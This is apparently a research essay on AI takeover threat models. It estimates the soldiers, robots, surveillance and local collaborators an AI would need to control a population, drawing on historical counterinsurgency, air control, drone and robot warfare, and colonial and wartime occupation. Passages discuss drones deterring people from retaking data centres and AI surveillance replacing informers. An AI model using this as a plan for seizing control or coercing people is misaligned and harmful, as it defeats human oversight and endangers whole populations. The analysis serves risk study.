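King calculates that Nairobi, Algiers and Belfast had an average of one member of the security forces for every 49 inhabitants, while Basra, Baghdad and Aleppo in this century had one for every 149. His table mistakenly lists Nairobi as having one for every 50 people, but 20,000 troops in a city of 100,000 is one for every five. Correcting this lowers the earlier average to one for every 38 and widens the gap. In Basra, a city of about 1.3 million, the British battalion commander told his general that he could put fewer than 200 soldiers on the streets at once.

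A handful of cities is too few to show that the size of the security force decided the outcome. King himself attributes much of the American success in Iraq in 2007 to Sunni militias changing sides. The French drove the rebels out of Algiers, but King says the methods they used later lost them the war.

### From one city to the world

The table below multiplies three of Quinlivan's ratios by different populations. It uses rounded figures of 340 million people for the United States and 8.3 billion for the world.

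| Population | At 2.3 per 1,000 (everyday American policing) | At 6.6 per 1,000 (Dominican Republic) | At 20 per 1,000 (Malaya, Northern Ireland) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City of 1 million | 2,300 | 6,600 | 20,000 |
| Country of 10 million | 23,000 | 66,000 | 200,000 |
| United States | 780,000 | 2.2 million | 6.8 million |
| World | 19 million | 55 million | 166 million |

These numbers give a sense of scale, but they aren't requirements. The ratio needed depends mostly on how many people resist and how hard. In Germany, just after it had lost a war, about two constables per 1,000 people were enough for ordinary police work. Resistance is rarely spread evenly, so a ruler could concentrate forces in a few hostile cities and leave quieter places to the usual police. An AI without the state's cooperation would also have to find the first 2.3 per 1,000.

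A foreign army needs more people than the table shows, because its soldiers have to rotate home. Quinlivan calculates that if a third of an army is deployed and tours last six months, each soldier gets only a year between tours. In 1995, keeping 10 soldiers per 1,000 residents in a single city of a million could have taken about a quarter of the regular US Army's infantry battalions. He concluded that many countries were too big for outsiders to stabilise.

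Robots could work day and night without leave. A guard post staffed around the clock needs 168 hours of cover a week, which takes more than four people working 40 hours each. If one robot could do the work of four guards, the ratio of 20 per 1,000 people would fall to about 5, or 1.7 million robots for the United States and about 40 million for the world. The real reduction would be smaller, because deployed soldiers work more than 40 hours a week and robots need charging and repair. The estimate also depends on robots being able to search a house and hold a prisoner as well as soldiers can.

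### Finding opponents takes more people than fighting them

Governments usually outnumber insurgents by a wide margin. In Malaya, the British had over 100,000 full-time soldiers and police against about 8,000 insurgents, in a population of 5.5 million. The difficulty was identifying the insurgents, because they made up only about one in 700 people and most of the others didn't inform on them.

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that neighbours often know who is helping the rebels but stay silent because informers risk being killed in revenge. People inform when they expect the government to protect them, which depends on whether its forces control the village at night as well as by day. On this account, many people side with whoever controls the area, whatever they thought beforehand.

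Kalyvas used this to predict where armed groups would kill selected individuals rather than at random. If two sides are equally strong in a village, people keep quiet because either side could punish them. If one side has complete control, few of its enemies are left. Selective killing should be most common in between, where one side is dominant but its enemies are still active. His evidence from the Greek civil war in the 1940s largely fitted this pattern.

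Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter turned the idea into an economic model in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (2011). Rebels choose how much violence to use, and the government chooses how much to spend on security and public services. Civilians decide whether to tell the government what they know, weighing the benefits of government control against the risk of retaliation. Services can therefore reduce violence even if nobody becomes more loyal, because they give people something to lose if the rebels win. The paper found that reconstruction spending in Iraq reduced violence from the summer of 2007, but not before. By then, more American troops were in the country and could protect people who talked.

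In both accounts, soldiers on the street make it safer to inform, and good information lets a government arrest the right people. Without it, the government has to punish on suspicion, which frightens the innocent as much as the guilty and gives both a reason to turn to the rebels for protection. *Government Responses to Asymmetric Threats* (Radziszewski 2024) reviewed research published between 2002 and 2022. Indiscriminate violence and repression helped governments in 37.5% of the relevant findings and harmed them in the rest. Military presence and conventional operations, which the review counts together, helped in 60%. The review counted published results without weighing their quality, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

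### Mechanised armies and missing information

If the number of soldiers matters because they talk to civilians, replacing them with machines could make an army worse at fighting insurgents. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) tested this idea with data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Great powers defeated insurgents in nearly 81% of wars before the First World War but in 40% after it, and weaker states' success rate fell similarly.

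Lyall and Wilson attribute much of the change to the way armies get their supplies. Nineteenth-century soldiers bought, demanded or stole food from local people, so they learned who held power in a village and who hated whom. They were often brutal, but they knew whom to punish. A modern army brings its own fuel and spare parts, uses many of its soldiers to operate and maintain vehicles, and lives on large bases. Its soldiers therefore learn less about local people, which Lyall and Wilson call "information starvation".

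One estimate, based on wars since 1918, is that going from the least to the most mechanised army halves a government's chance of victory. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 7% to an 89% reduction. Since 1945, governments that used helicopters won four of 32 wars, while those without them won 41 of 103.

Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions that controlled neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004 to see how relying on vehicles might cause defeat. The 101st Air Assault Division had about 68 soldiers for each vehicle, and the 4th Infantry Division had ten. The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The larger task force that included the 4th averaged 169, mostly in vehicles. A soldier from the 101st said, "It's impossible to conduct 'eye/hand' contact at 20-30 miles an hour."

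Local people gave the 101st Airborne Division no regular tips in May 2003, but by January 2004 they were giving it about 370 a week. The division arrested an average of 11 people a day, while the 4th Infantry Division arrested 33 a day in an area with about half as many inhabitants. The 4th often detained whole groups because it couldn't tell who mattered. A Defense Department official estimated that 80% of the prisoners captured by the 4th's artillery brigade had been in the wrong place at the wrong time.

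Vehicles probably don't explain all of this. The 4th's area included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace, and the 101st's included many Kurds, who were mostly friendly to the Americans. The divisions also had different commanders. Wilson had been a division's chief of plans in Iraq, and much of the detailed evidence comes from the 101st's own records. The survey covered only 25 soldiers and marines. Lyall and Wilson call the comparison suggestive.

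The historical data have weaknesses too. The main measure of mechanisation describes a country's whole army, which may differ from the force it sent to fight the insurgents. Helicopter use may be a sign of a difficult war as well as a cause of defeat. Nationalism and world opinion also changed during the twentieth century. Lyall and Wilson checked for this by comparing wars within the same decade, and mechanised armies still did worse. But this doesn't rule out every other difference between armies.

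An AI that relied on robots would have the most mechanised force in history. But Lyall and Wilson's explanation is about contact with the population, and a robot, unlike a tank, could talk to people. It might speak the local dialect better than most foreign soldiers. This could matter a good deal, because since 1945 governments have tended to do worse where people speak more languages. People might still not confide in a robot, because it wouldn't be risking its life. American soldiers thought that Iraqis talked to them partly because the soldiers walked the same dangerous streets.

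### AI surveillance as a substitute for informers

An AI could read messages, track phones, recognise faces and notice who meets whom for everyone in a country at once, so it might not need anyone to confide in it. Human secret police could never monitor everyone because they didn't have enough people to listen to the recordings.

The 101st made 11 arrests a day. Even if each had occupied 50 soldiers for a whole day, arrests would have taken only 550 of its 20,000 soldiers. Most of the others were patrolling, guarding places, supplying the division or doing other work. If an AI already knew whom to arrest, the remaining police work might need a much smaller force than the historical ratios imply, which is the strongest reason to think those ratios could mislead.

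Some evidence from Iraq supports the idea. In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015), Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann compared the spread of mobile phone coverage between 2004 and 2009 with records of attacks. Violence fell where coverage improved, even though phones could have helped insurgents to organise. This was probably because people could inform without anyone seeing them talk to a soldier, and because the Americans could listen in. There was still an army nearby to act on what it learned. But in *Technology and Collective Action* (2013), Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach found that better coverage in Africa went with more organised violence.

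*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, offers a closer test of AI. It studied facial recognition purchases by local governments in China. Local governments bought more of it after unrest, and places that had bought more afterwards had less unrest than the researchers would otherwise have expected. This is good evidence that AI can help a government prevent protests. But the state already had police, officials and party members in every neighbourhood, and nobody was fighting an armed insurgency. The purchases made an existing force more effective but did not replace it.

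Watching everybody also produces mistakes, and when insurgents are rare, even a small error rate can make most arrests wrong. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of a million are insurgents, a slightly smaller share than in Malaya. A system that detects 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would pick out 990 insurgents and 9,990 innocent people. Ten out of every 11 arrests would be wrong, a worse record than the 4th Division's artillery brigade had. If the system flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, about nine out of ten arrests would be right. A very accurate AI could therefore avoid much of the anger that clumsy armies have caused. Insurgents would try to make it less accurate by leaving their phones at home, covering their faces and passing messages by hand.

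Better information helps least when people resist openly. When Algerian nationalists called a general strike in Algiers in January 1957, the French didn't need informers to see which shops were shut. Paratroopers levered open the shutters and dragged the shopkeepers to work. France had sent 4,600 paratroopers, on top of the forces already there, and the old quarter at the centre of the fighting had about 70,000 inhabitants. An AI facing a similar strike could identify everyone who had stayed at home, but it would still have to get them to work. It could threaten to cut off their money or ration cards. That might work on many of them, but threatening people's food can also lead them to protest.

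Knowing where opponents are is more useful for killing them than for governing the place where they live. In the battle of Sadr City, a Baghdad district of 1.2 million people, American forces tracked militia fighters almost perfectly and killed about 600 in three weeks, mostly from the air. About 3,000 American soldiers fought alongside Iraqi allies, but according to King, they never tried to clear and hold the district. He expects autonomous technology to strengthen smaller armies but thinks numbers will still be crucial. He wrote that in early 2022, before AI could hold a fluent conversation or run long tasks by itself, so his forecast is weaker evidence than his historical figures.

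### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from a city where many people actively resisted the authorities and AI surveillance improved while the number of police and soldiers fell. If the authorities could still collect taxes, make arrests and protect informers a year or two later, AI would have replaced much of the force. Researchers would have to count militias, contractors and paid neighbourhood watchers too, because a government can reduce its official numbers by giving them the work. Comparing districts that got the same technology at different times would help separate its effect from a change in public mood.

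Neither Iraq nor China provides this test, because large numbers of soldiers or police stayed in both. Trials of patrol robots could answer a smaller part of the question by recording whether residents report crimes to a robot as readily as to an officer on foot, particularly where criminals punish people who report them.

How far surveillance lowers the required ratio of security forces to population matters more than whether it lowers it at all. If surveillance cut the ratio for a hostile population from 20 per 1,000 to 10, controlling the whole United States against determined resistance would still take 3.4 million people or machines. If it cut the ratio to 2, the total would be 680,000, which is fewer than the number of police officers the country would have at Quinlivan's peacetime rate, so a ruler who kept the loyalty of the existing police would not need a new army.

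## Whether force from a distance can replace troops on the ground

A ruler who could punish disobedience from the air might need far fewer soldiers and police on the ground. Britain tried this in Iraq a century ago, the United States relied heavily on bombers in Vietnam and drones in Pakistan, and Ukraine now sends robots to do some of the infantry's work. None of these campaigns shows that machines can hold an inhabited place by themselves, but some of the obstacles were technical, and AI could remove them.

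### British air control in Iraq

Britain took Iraq from the Ottoman Empire in the First World War, and in 1920 much of the country rebelled. Britain already had 60,200 troops there and had to send over 29,000 more. The fighting cost £40 million, and 1,040 soldiers died or went missing. The Royal Air Force (RAF) then offered to police Iraq for a fraction of the cost. The RAF was only a few years old and badly needed a role of its own, because the army and navy wanted it back under their control. In October 1922 it took command of all British military operations in Iraq, with eight squadrons of aircraft and four companies of armoured cars, as the historian James Corum recounts in *Air Control*.

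Under "air control", aircraft replaced the columns of soldiers that Britain used to send to burn the villages and crops of rebellious tribes. It worked best when the demand was simple. In 1933 Yemeni tribesmen raided a tribe under British protection near Aden, stealing livestock and taking hostages. When the British threatened to bomb them, the raiders returned the animals, the remaining hostages and the ransom money. In Iraq the RAF bombed tribes that refused to pay their taxes, and others soon began to pay. The tribes knew exactly what the British wanted, and the British could easily check whether they had done it. Even so, somebody on the ground had to collect the taxes and report who hadn't paid.

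The RAF also needed people to tell it where to strike. *Advancing Deterrence and Eradicating Agency*, a student journal article about the revolt and the start of air control, describes pilots attacking villages based on intelligence from agents on the ground.

Part of the saving came from using soldiers that other governments paid for. The British government announced that it had withdrawn its army from Iraq, but Indian army brigades took its place, and the government of India paid for them. At least one brigade stayed until the 1930s. Britain also organised an Iraqi army, which the Iraqi state paid for. By 1926 this army had six infantry battalions, four cavalry regiments and four artillery batteries. The RAF's supporters gradually left these forces out of their accounts. One 1945 account of air control in Iraq doesn't mention the army at all.

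Ground forces were necessary whenever trouble grew beyond banditry. The RAF bombed the capital of the Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud for several months with no noticeable effect on his supporters' morale. His supporters camouflaged their camps and moved at night, so pilots often failed to spot them. Driving him into exile took three years and columns of soldiers and police. When he returned in 1930, the British prohibited the bombing of villages because it would probably win him support. Aircraft scouted for the Iraqi army and attacked Mahmud's men only after soldiers had found and pinned them down.

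Better technology would have solved some of these problems. Of 182 bombs that the RAF dropped on tribesmen on India's north-west frontier in November 1928, 102 missed the target villages, and pilots sometimes attacked friendly villages by mistake. Drones that watched a valley day and night would make far fewer of these errors. Corum found that a tribe typically stopped raiding after an attack and started again a year or so later. Drones could punish raids faster and more reliably, which might deter the tribe permanently.

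Better aircraft seem less likely to have helped in towns. During the Arab revolt in Palestine from 1936 to 1939, the local RAF commander, Arthur Harris, suggested dropping a large bomb on "each village that speaks out of turn". The army rejected the idea, and Britain sent thousands of troops. Corum thinks air control would have failed there, partly because Palestine had good communications and news of any mistake would have spread abroad. Even if an AI ignored bad publicity, bombing a town would deprive it of the workshops, power lines and skilled workers that made the town worth ruling.

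### Bombing by numbers in Vietnam

The United States dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every inhabitant of South Vietnam, and at the peak it also had more than half a million troops there. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2017) measured the effects of the bombing by comparing hamlets that were almost equally secure but had different chances of being bombed. A computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score between 1 and 5, then rounded the score to the nearest whole number. The planners who used these scores to help choose targets saw only the rounded number, so a hamlet that scored 2.49 appeared as a 2 and was more likely to be bombed than one that scored 2.51, which appeared as a 3.

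Any later difference between such hamlets is therefore probably due to the bombing. Dell and Querubin found that the hamlets were similar beforehand, and they found no sign that commanders used the scores to decide where to send ground troops. They also found that hamlets on either side of a threshold fared alike during a 1969 trial in which the computer calculated the scores but nobody distributed them.

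The table shows the estimated effect of an average amount of bombing, compared with none, on the communist insurgents (the Viet Cong) and on life under the government.

| Outcome | Change, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The village has a squad of Viet Cong guerrillas | +27 |
| The Viet Cong's political branch is active | +25 |
| The Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
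| The local government collects taxes | −25 |
| Children have access to a primary school | −16 |
| People take part in non-communist organisations | −13 |

These effects are large, given that only 38% of the villages had a guerrilla squad on average. Bombing also led to more bombing, because a hamlet that became less secure got a lower score the next quarter, which made it more likely to be bombed again. An automated targeting system could repeat this mistake much faster if its designers treated resistance as a reason for more strikes.

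Bombing backfired partly because many of the Viet Cong were part-time fighters who lived among their neighbours. Half the bombs from one common type of aircraft landed more than 447 feet from the target, so they could easily hit civilians instead. People who had lost relatives had a reason to join the insurgents or stop talking to the government.

Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between a military region run by the US Army and one run by the Marines. The Army relied on heavy firepower, while the Marines placed small units in villages, where they worked with local forces and built schools and roads. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, and people in the region had a better opinion of both the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. Other differences between the Army and the Marines may have contributed, but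 the comparison suggests that troops living among the population improved security and public opinion in ways that firepower didn't.

An earlier study, *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011), also found that bombing strengthened the insurgents. It compared bombing in September 1969 with later Viet Cong activity in the same places, and used Viet Cong activity in July and August to try to isolate the effect of the bombs. Dell and Querubin object that places where the insurgents were already active in the summer would probably have seen more Viet Cong activity in the autumn even without the bombing. Their own study avoids this problem by using the rounding of scores, so it is the stronger evidence.

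Indiscriminate force doesn't always backfire. Dell and Querubin cite a study of Chechnya by Jason Lyall, which found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in villages that Russian artillerymen shelled at more or less random intervals. But Russia also had soldiers on the ground in Chechnya, and a fall in attacks doesn't show that anyone could govern the villages from a distance.

### Drone strikes in Pakistan

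Drones can watch a target for hours and hit a single house or car, so an AI using them might avoid much of the harm that bombing did in Vietnam. The best evidence on this comes from Pakistan, where the United States used drones against militants in places it did not occupy.

Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, compared detailed records of strikes and terrorist attacks from 2007 to 2011. They found that strikes were associated with fewer and less deadly attacks, and with fewer killings of tribal elders by militants. Mir, in *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, drew on interviews and other research in Pakistan and the United States. He concluded that strikes between 2004 and 2014 had weakened the armed groups they targeted despite harming civilians, which he found troubling.

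Other researchers reached less favourable conclusions. Mahmood and Jetter (2019) studied 420 strikes between 2006 and 2016 and found that they appeared to encourage terrorism. Militant violence may also lead to strikes, so they estimated the strikes' effect using changes in the wind, which can affect drone flights but shouldn't otherwise make militants more or less violent. *Are Drone Strikes Effective in Afghanistan and Pakistan?* (2011) found that strikes affected militant violence in Pakistan but had no significant effect on it in Afghanistan.

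Some of this disagreement may arise because the studies measure different things. A strike that kills a group's commanders can weaken that group while angering other people enough to start attacks of their own. It can also leave the group with new leaders who struggle to control its members. Mir could therefore be right about the targeted groups, and Mahmood and Jetter right about terrorism in general. Johnston and Sarbahi's study covers fewer years and shows an association that may have other causes.

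The larger difference from Vietnam is what the United States was trying to do. In Pakistan it wanted to stop certain organisations from planning and carrying out attacks. A group whose leaders have to avoid phones, meetings and cars is less dangerous, even if local people resent the drones. In Vietnam the United States wanted people to pay taxes, send their children to school and cooperate with a friendly government. Bombing couldn't make people do these things, and it gave many of them a reason to refuse.

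The studies of Pakistan barely cover government. Their most relevant finding is about tribal elders, who have authority in their communities. If drones kept militants from killing elders, they made it easier for the elders to keep running local affairs. The drones would then have contributed to order, but the elders would still be the ones keeping it.

At some stages of an AI takeover, suppressing organisations could be enough. People who wanted to retake a data centre by force would have to meet, gather weapons and travel there, and armed drones could make all of this extremely dangerous. Getting people to keep the data centre running is a different task, because a drone can follow an engineer to work and a camera can show that a pump has stopped, but neither can show whether the engineer is unable to repair it or only pretending to be.

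### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ground robots can do things that aircraft can't, such as carry heavy loads to a bunker, bring back the wounded and stay in one place for weeks. No one else is known to have used as many of them as Ukraine. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky reported that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners without any infantry. The Insider's *Robots in arms* describes this as the first such case. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports that a robot with a machine gun held another position for about 45 days.

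Assaults by robots alone have since become more ambitious. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat carried an armed robot to the Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of land on the Black Sea that Ukrainian commandos had raided in person two years earlier. In November, Russian sources reported an attack by 28 armed robots near the town of Lyman and said Russian forces had repelled it. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relays these reports without confirming the figures.

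Holding a trench is much simpler than holding a town, because a robot in a trench can treat anyone who approaches from the enemy's side as a threat. In a town, it would have to tell a few enemies from everyone else, as the British had to in Malaya. The robots' record in Ukraine shows that machines can keep an army from taking ground, but it provides very little evidence about whether they could police a population.

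Most of the robots don't fight. Bidochko (2026) reports in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that combat accounts for only 2% of ground robots' tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion devoted to them. About 95% of the tasks are carrying supplies or evacuating people. The brigade's monthly deliveries by robot rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later, and it says that robots now evacuate all its dead and wounded soldiers from the battlefield.

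The Ukrainian army's official figures show the same growth nationally. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) gives 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots for January 2026 and 25,143 for August, when there was one every 107 seconds on average. Robots can already do some of an army's logistics under fire, at least over the last few kilometres and on routes people have chosen.

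Ground robots get destroyed very often. The head of Tencore, a Ukrainian robot maker, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day. In another case, a wounded soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, and six robots sent to rescue him never reached him. The seventh made a 64-kilometre journey and brought him back alive.

Ukraine accepts losses like these because they save soldiers, and it can sustain them because more than 200 Ukrainian manufacturers supply replacements. In *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* (2026), Bidochko adds that Ukraine's drones still rely on imported components, mostly Chinese. How much an AI could do with such machines in a long war would depend partly on how quickly it could have more built.

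Russian losses are even less certain. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's own count since 2022 was only 3,213. The higher figure may include robots that were hit but not destroyed, or the two counts may use different methods. Either way, claims about robots in this war should be treated as cautiously as claims about tanks.

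### The people behind the robots

Human operators steer most of Ukraine's ground robots by video from a safer place. Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally requires another operator. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) concludes that such robots don't greatly reduce the number of people an army needs. They do move people away from danger, so an operator survives when a robot is destroyed.

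The Lowy Institute reports that one unit sent a robot on 18 trips in a month, and it was moving for 88.5 hours, or about 4.9 hours a trip. If that was typical, the missions in August took about 124,000 hours of driving, with around 166 robots moving at any moment. Driving them would have taken about 700 people working 40 hours a week. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because this estimate is based on one robot in one unit.

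Seven hundred drivers are few for a war of this size, but the robots also depend on many other people whom the official mission counts leave out. These people plan routes, load supplies, charge batteries, fly drones overhead to look for danger, and recover and repair damaged machines. Every unit that uses ground robots needs people for this work, and Ukraine nearly doubled the number of such units between January and May 2026, from 117 to 230.

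AI could take over the driving first, since that consists of watching a screen and sending commands, and it is already starting to do so. In late November, a robot belonging to a Ukrainian National Guard regiment covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). Soldiers had scanned the route in advance, and the crew watched for mines and Russian drones during the trip. A few days later, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reported that Tencore had announced a much longer mission.

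These trips weaken RAND's argument, made in April, that autonomous driving on a battlefield is too difficult for now, but they are still unusual. Bidochko quotes the head of another robotics company, Ark Robotics, who estimated that no more than 1% of the systems used in combat were truly autonomous.

A robot that could drive itself would also be harder to stop. At present, radio jamming, bad weather or a hill can cut the connection to the operator and leave the robot stranded. Cables can't be jammed, but they limit the robot's range and can break. A robot with enough computing power on board wouldn't need a constant connection, though RAND notes that this makes it more expensive and complicated. Even with better software, someone would still have to load the supplies and pull the robot out when it gets stuck in mud.

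Even people who know military robots well disagree about how far they can replace soldiers. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, has argued that units using ground robots could need up to 30% fewer infantry at the front by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80% fewer. His forecast is compatible with RAND's conclusion if many of the soldiers no longer needed at the front move to workshops and control rooms. He may be optimistic, since he leads the corps best known for its robots.

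His corps carried out the most thorough test so far in Operation Vivaldi, which pushed Russian forces back near Lyman between March and October 2026. A battalion commander estimated in November that robots were handling about 80% of the corps's frontline logistics, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). At one point a large drone dropped a ground robot behind Russian positions.

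Infantry still had to advance. Terajima (2026), in *Inside Ukraine's secret counteroffensive in heavily fortified Donbas*, describes a soldier who crossed a mined field and a river under artillery fire before a swarm of drones began to hunt him. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power*, calls Vivaldi a classic combined-arms operation "with a robotic twist". He estimates that Ukraine regained about 88 square kilometres, less than a third of the 277 the corps claims.

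The outnumbered corps did remarkably well to retake land from a dug-in enemy, and robots evidently helped. But the corps used them alongside infantry, artillery and aircraft, so its success can't show what the robots would have achieved alone.

### Testing whether machines can hold a town

Ukraine could provide better evidence if its army retook a village where people still lived and left only machines to hold it. Besides keeping Russian soldiers out, the machines would have to let residents come and go, find a saboteur in a block of flats, and take him away without killing his neighbours. If soldiers came in to do these things, the village would still be controlled by troops, with the machines serving as their sensors.

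A convincing test would last at least several months, in a place where many residents wanted the machines gone and had some means of resisting. It would need that long because people often stay quiet for the first few weeks of an occupation, while they find out what the new rulers will tolerate. The machines would also have to keep working even if residents blocked roads with furniture, covered cameras with paint or stole batteries. Today's robots would find it hard to fix these problems, though a person could do so easily.

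Observers would have to record who did the repairs and whether soldiers were close enough to step in, since residents might obey a few drones partly because there is a barracks an hour away. They would also have to record what the residents did. If the mayor, the police and the waterworks staff kept working because they feared the drones, that would show that drones could coerce a town, but the town's own people would still be running it.

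## How far occupiers can rule through local people

Occupiers have usually governed through a territory's own officials or chiefs, a method known as indirect rule. It can take very few outsiders, which supports the view that an AI could rule without many robots. But attempts to rule other countries have also failed with heavy losses, as in Iraq after 2003. An AI without a large robot workforce would need local people to govern for it, so it matters why some occupations succeed with few outsiders and others fail.

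### A few officials and millions of subjects

The Indian Civil Service, the elite that ran British India, never had more than 1,200 members, according to Ewing's *Administering India*. Richens (2009), in *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'*, counted barely 3,000 European administrators in the provinces and districts of Britain, France and Belgium's African colonies in the late 1930s. They governed nearly 90 million people.

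| Territory | Administrators | Inhabitants per administrator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India, 1921 | at most 1,200 | at least 265,000 |
| Niger, late 1930s | 6 | 203,000 |
| Nigeria, late 1930s | 353 | 56,000 |
| Kenya, late 1930s | 164 | 19,000 |
| Belgian Congo, late 1930s | 728 | 15,000 |
| French Congo, late 1930s | 66 | 5,800 |

The Indian ratio uses the 1921 census, which counted about 319 million people. The figures for Niger and the French Congo are estimates.

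These counts leave out most of the people who did the work of governing. Administrators in Africa relied on African clerks, interpreters and police, and above all on chiefs. In 1937 Nigeria had only 193 European military personnel for about 20 million inhabitants, so nearly all the soldiers available to put down a revolt were African too.

India had a much larger army, with an official strength of 60,514 British and 137,088 Indian regular soldiers in April 1924, according to Hansard (1925), the record of the British Parliament. That was still only about 0.6 soldiers for every 1,000 people, compared with about 20 soldiers and police in Malaya during the insurgency there. Britain could manage with so few as long as revolts stayed local, because it could move troops to wherever one broke out. It also needed few officials across the empire, according to the National Archives' *UK Government*,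 because local elites did much of the daily governing, backed by the threat of military intervention.

Historians disagree about what held this system together. Anthony Kirk-Greene, who coined the phrase "thin white line", emphasised the administrators' own confidence and competence. Richens gives more weight to the Africans who worked with them. The colonial government could rule through chiefs whose authority people already accepted. Africans also competed with one another for land and office, often by claiming that tradition was on their side. This turned many quarrels away from the government. In 1930 a British official in Ghana reported that the disturbances there were always fights between factions.

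To keep the help of local elites, the colonial powers demanded less of them. Customary authorities opposed British attempts to introduce private ownership of land, and France tolerated slavery in West Africa because it depended on African elites. Indirect rule worked best where a strong local state already existed, as in northern Nigeria. Elsewhere, officials had to appoint chiefs and hope that people would accept them.

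Ruling through local people might be enough for an AI that only wanted to collect taxes and avoid unrest, but an AI that needed people to build chip factories and power stations would demand much more of them than British colonial rulers usually did.

However, an AI would have plenty of administrators. The 300 million copies in Karnofsky's scenario would be one for every 28 people in the world, compared with one administrator for every 28,000 people in colonial Africa. The copies could speak every local language and listen to every complaint, but they could not ride out to a village with a police escort, so they would still need people to go in their place.

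### What stood behind the Dutch surrender

Critics of RAND's extinction report cited the bombing of Rotterdam as evidence that taking control requires little killing. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of its population.

The percentage is right, but it leaves out the army. Germany bombed Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, the fifth day of its invasion, when German troops were already fighting in the city. The Germans then threatened to bomb Utrecht, and the Dutch commander surrendered because he could not realistically stop them. More than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in the campaign.

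The Dutch queen and her ministers had escaped to London and continued the war from there. Germany put the country under a civilian administration headed by the Austrian Nazi Arthur Seyss-Inquart, which EHRI's *General Introduction Part II* describes as dominated by the SS and the Nazi Party. The Dutch civil service kept working under this administration. Instructions from before the war told officials to stay at their posts if this would serve the population better than leaving. Many also feared that Dutch Nazis would replace them if they resigned, and they needed their salaries. The officials who stayed registered the country's roughly 140,000 Jews, and Dutch police and railway workers helped Germany to deport them. The Nazis murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews.

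Dutch workers became harder to control as the war went on. In February 1941 people in and around Amsterdam went on strike against the persecution of the Jews, and the Germans broke the strike within days. In the spring of 1943 Germany ordered former Dutch soldiers back into captivity. This set off a much larger wave of strikes, and the Germans killed well over a hundred people to end it. In September 1944, with Allied troops in the south of the country, about 30,000 railway workers walked out at the request of the Dutch government in London and stayed out until the liberation. Germany had to bring in its own railway staff to keep military trains moving, but an AI that ruled the whole world would have no outside workers to bring in.

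Denmark was at first even easier to occupy. Germany set up no formal occupation authority there and made its demands largely through diplomats, according to the Nuremberg trial records held by Harvard Law School. The king, parliament and cabinet stayed in place. In August 1943, after strikes and sabotage, the cabinet refused a German demand for harsher measures and stopped governing. Senior Danish civil servants kept the ministries running, but Germany came to rely more on its own police.

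The Rotterdam example therefore supports part of the critics' argument. A few deaths can lead millions of people to stop fighting, and most officials may then keep working for years. But keeping them obedient can still become harder, and Germany could do it only because it had soldiers and police in the country.

### The conquistadors and their allies

In 2020 Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*, used sixteenth-century conquests to argue that an AI would not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he had defeated the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. By 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

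Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors' technology was better than their enemies' but not overwhelmingly so, and that they owed much of their success to strategy and diplomacy. In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings in allies who can fight the next battle. This resembles Singh's account of coups, in which officers join the side they expect to win.

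The conquerors' armies were therefore much larger than the numbers above suggest. For the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up at most about 1% of his army. The precedent is good evidence that someone can start with very few soldiers and end up ruling an empire, but not that they could do it without local allies.

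Many readers objected that European diseases mostly explained the conquests. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox arrived after Cortés had already killed the emperor and fled the capital, that it also struck Cortés's allies, and that disease did not help the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean. He stood by his conclusion after reading several histories.

Kokotajlo's reply is strongest for the Portuguese, but they wanted ports and did not try to govern the empires behind those ports. Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war, and smallpox swept Mexico before the capital fell. Kokotajlo's list includes no conquest of a whole empire without an epidemic. He also mentioned perhaps half a dozen to a dozen expeditions in the Americas that found little and died of starvation or similar causes, though he knew of no other empires there as large as the two that fell.

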